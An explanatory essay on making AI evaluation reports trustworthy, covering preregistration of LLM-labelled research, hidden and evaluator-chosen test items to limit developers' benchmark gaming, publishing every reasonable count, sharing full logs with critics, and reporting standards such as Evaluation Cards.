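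The obvious way to evade preregistration is to explore first and register afterwards. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the rule matters more for cheap experiments, because researchers can try so many versions. In her template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but readers still have to trust the answer.

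*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes a better safeguard for research that uses a language model to label data. Researchers register their analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model didn't exist when they registered the analysis, they can't have tuned their prompts to it.

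The researchers tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. A set of prompts and settings that produced a false finding on one model failed to produce one on the next model 74% of the time in the first task and 73% in the second. In a preregistered test on a new model, six of seven false findings disappeared.

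Seven cases is a small sample, and the result is compatible with a true rate as low as 42%. The food-diary test was also lenient. It counted a finding as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, while a significance test on the 100 diaries would have required 59%. Some findings may have disappeared simply because they had barely passed. Even so, manipulating a result is much harder for a researcher who can't predict the next model than for one who can keep adjusting the prompt. The drawbacks are that researchers must wait for the next release and that about a quarter of the false findings still appeared when tested on it.

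### Letting the evaluator choose the test

A reporter who chooses the test items can prepare for them. Suppose there are 500 possible tasks and a developer has trained its model to pass 50 of them, while it passes 60% of the rest. On those 50 tasks, the model scores 100%. If the evaluator draws 50 tasks at random, about five will be ones the model has prepared for, and its expected score is

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%

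The developer learns something from every round of testing, however, even if the items change. Truong and Koyejo model this as a trade-off. With more items per round, the score contains less noise but the developer finds out faster what the evaluator tends to ask. If k is the number of items, the evaluator's loss is

σ²/k + γk/ρ

where σ measures how much results vary between items, γ is the harm from gaming, and ρ is the speed at which the evaluator corrects gaps in the test's coverage. The best number of items is σ√(ρ/γ). With σ = 5 and γ = 0.05, this is 5 items if ρ is 0.05 and 10 if ρ is 0.2. Nobody knows the true value of γ, so the formula is of little use for choosing an exact number. The more useful conclusion is that broad coverage makes the developer's knowledge harmless. If the test covers everything the evaluator cares about in the right proportions, a developer can prepare for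 it only by improving the model.

Truong and Koyejo also describe a way to slow the developer's learning about the hidden questions. The evaluator scores each model on a public set of questions and on a hidden one, and adds random noise to the difference between the scores. If the noisy difference is small, the evaluator publishes only the public score. Otherwise it publishes the hidden score. With suitable settings, an honest developer sees a hidden score only about 5% of the time, and so learns about the hidden questions 20 times more slowly. If a developer has trained on the public questions, the evaluator will usually publish the hidden score, which is lower.

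Keeping questions secret is difficult if the developer runs the model, because the questions then pass through its servers. The possible safeguards listed in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, include withholding the test questions and signing agreements not to train on them. Such agreements are hard to enforce, since an outsider would have trouble proving that a company had used a particular question. Writing new questions costs money, and they may be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare.

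### Publishing every reasonable count

When results can be counted in several defensible ways, the reporter can publish every count, as METR did with its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. This prevents the reporter from picking only the most flattering one.

Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and method of analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have selected three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

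A long list of results can also mislead. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, warns against treating the share of analyses that support a claim as the probability that the claim is true. The analyses are not a random sample of anything, and experts disagree about which ones belong on the list. Suppose three methods support a claim and three don't. Someone who adds ten trivial variations of a favourable method can raise the claim's support from 50% to 81% (13 of 16). It is safer to check which choices change the answer and whether those choices are sensible.

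The number of analyses can also become unmanageable. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which AI makes analyses so easy to run that economists would need about 7,000 checks per paper, instead of the usual 50 or so, to keep false findings from becoming more common.

### Giving a critic the full record

An evaluator can use opposed interests by requiring the reporter to give the complete log to a rival or an independent critic. A critic who knows the field may spot a tactic that the rules don't cover.

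Developers have good reasons to object to publishing logs, which may contain trade secrets or personal data. Publishing test questions would also allow other models to be trained on them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends agreed procedures for removing sensitive material and for giving approved people access to the rest. It also proposes a public list of each benchmark's known problems, which would let critics share what they find without publishing the logs.

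These compromises let the reporter evade the rule by removing too much or by approving only friendly critics, so the evaluator should choose the critic and decide disputes about what to remove. The critic also needs the right to publish without the reporter's approval, which METR lacked when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics can be selective too, so the evaluator should let the reporter reply when a critic quotes only the worst runs.

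### Reporting standards and their uptake

*Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, is an attempt to standardise how developers and others report AI tests. Its creators reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed researchers, engineers and policy staff, then built a website that combines published scores with descriptions of the models and benchmarks. For each result, the site shows whether the published information is enough to rerun the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other scores for the same model differ. Each page has a version for researchers and a plainer one for policymakers.

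The site covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but this measures how much its creators collected, not how many developers have adopted the format. What they found suggests that reporting is poor:

- For 96.5% of results, at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers none.
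- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- Among 181 sets of scores from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than the site's 5% threshold.
- None of the benchmarks had a link to a preregistration.

The missing settings don't show that developers were hiding anything, and some may exist in documents the site didn't collect. The site's creators chose not to grade developers or set a minimum standard, so the only penalty for leaving fields blank is any embarrassment it causes.

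Other standards address some of the same problems. Every Eval Ever, which supplies the site's test results, is a common format and public collection for evaluation data. It can convert files from widely used testing software such as HELM and Inspect, so evaluators don't have to fill in a new form. STREAM is one of several frameworks that list what a report should contain. *Evaluation Cards* says that most such frameworks remain proposals. For comparison, Vaccaro notes that the US register of clinical trials, which opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries. Journals and US law back that register, but no comparable requirement supports the AI standards.

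### Are these reforms oversold?

Hullman thinks that reformers have claimed too much for practices such as preregistration. She is writing about AI systems that review scientific papers, but much of her argument applies here. An analysis suggested by the data can be valid if the calculation accounts for how the researcher chose it. Replication doesn't prove a result, since a flawed test can give the same wrong answer every time. Hullman concludes that any set of measurable signs of quality can be gamed, and that people will put their effort into whatever the reviewer checks.

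This argument is strong against using preregistration as a badge of quality, but weaker against rules that only reveal what the reporter did. The corrections Hullman prefers, such as adjusting for the number of tests, need the information that a register provides. A completeness audit is a basic integrity check, like checking whether the code reproduces the reported numbers, and Hullman accepts such checks as long as nobody treats passing them as evidence of good science.

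Rules also achieve little if nobody enforces them. Hullman cites a study of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration. AI reviewers could compare papers with their preregistrations with little effort, and Hullman allows for this use.

Another fair objection is that these rules burden reporters. Vaccaro concedes that a detailed plan takes time and may commit researchers to an analysis they later think inferior. Hullman adds that compulsory plans would favour questions that are easy to specify in advance over exploratory work, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. It makes sense to save the strictest rules for claims that someone will use to make an expensive or dangerous decision. A regulator could demand a register and an outside log for a safety test without asking the same of a student comparing prompts.

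The hardest problem is that reporters can still manipulate choices the rules don't cover. A developer that has to register every official test may first compare versions of its model on similar questions of its own, then register a single official test. It may also design a test that its model can hardly fail. *NovaFabric*'s developers did this by accident. An early draft reported that their software had removed every secret from its records, but they later found that the scenarios behind this figure contained no secrets. In the one scenario that did contain a secret, the software had missed it every time. Registering these tests and auditing the register for missing ones would not have exposed the problem.
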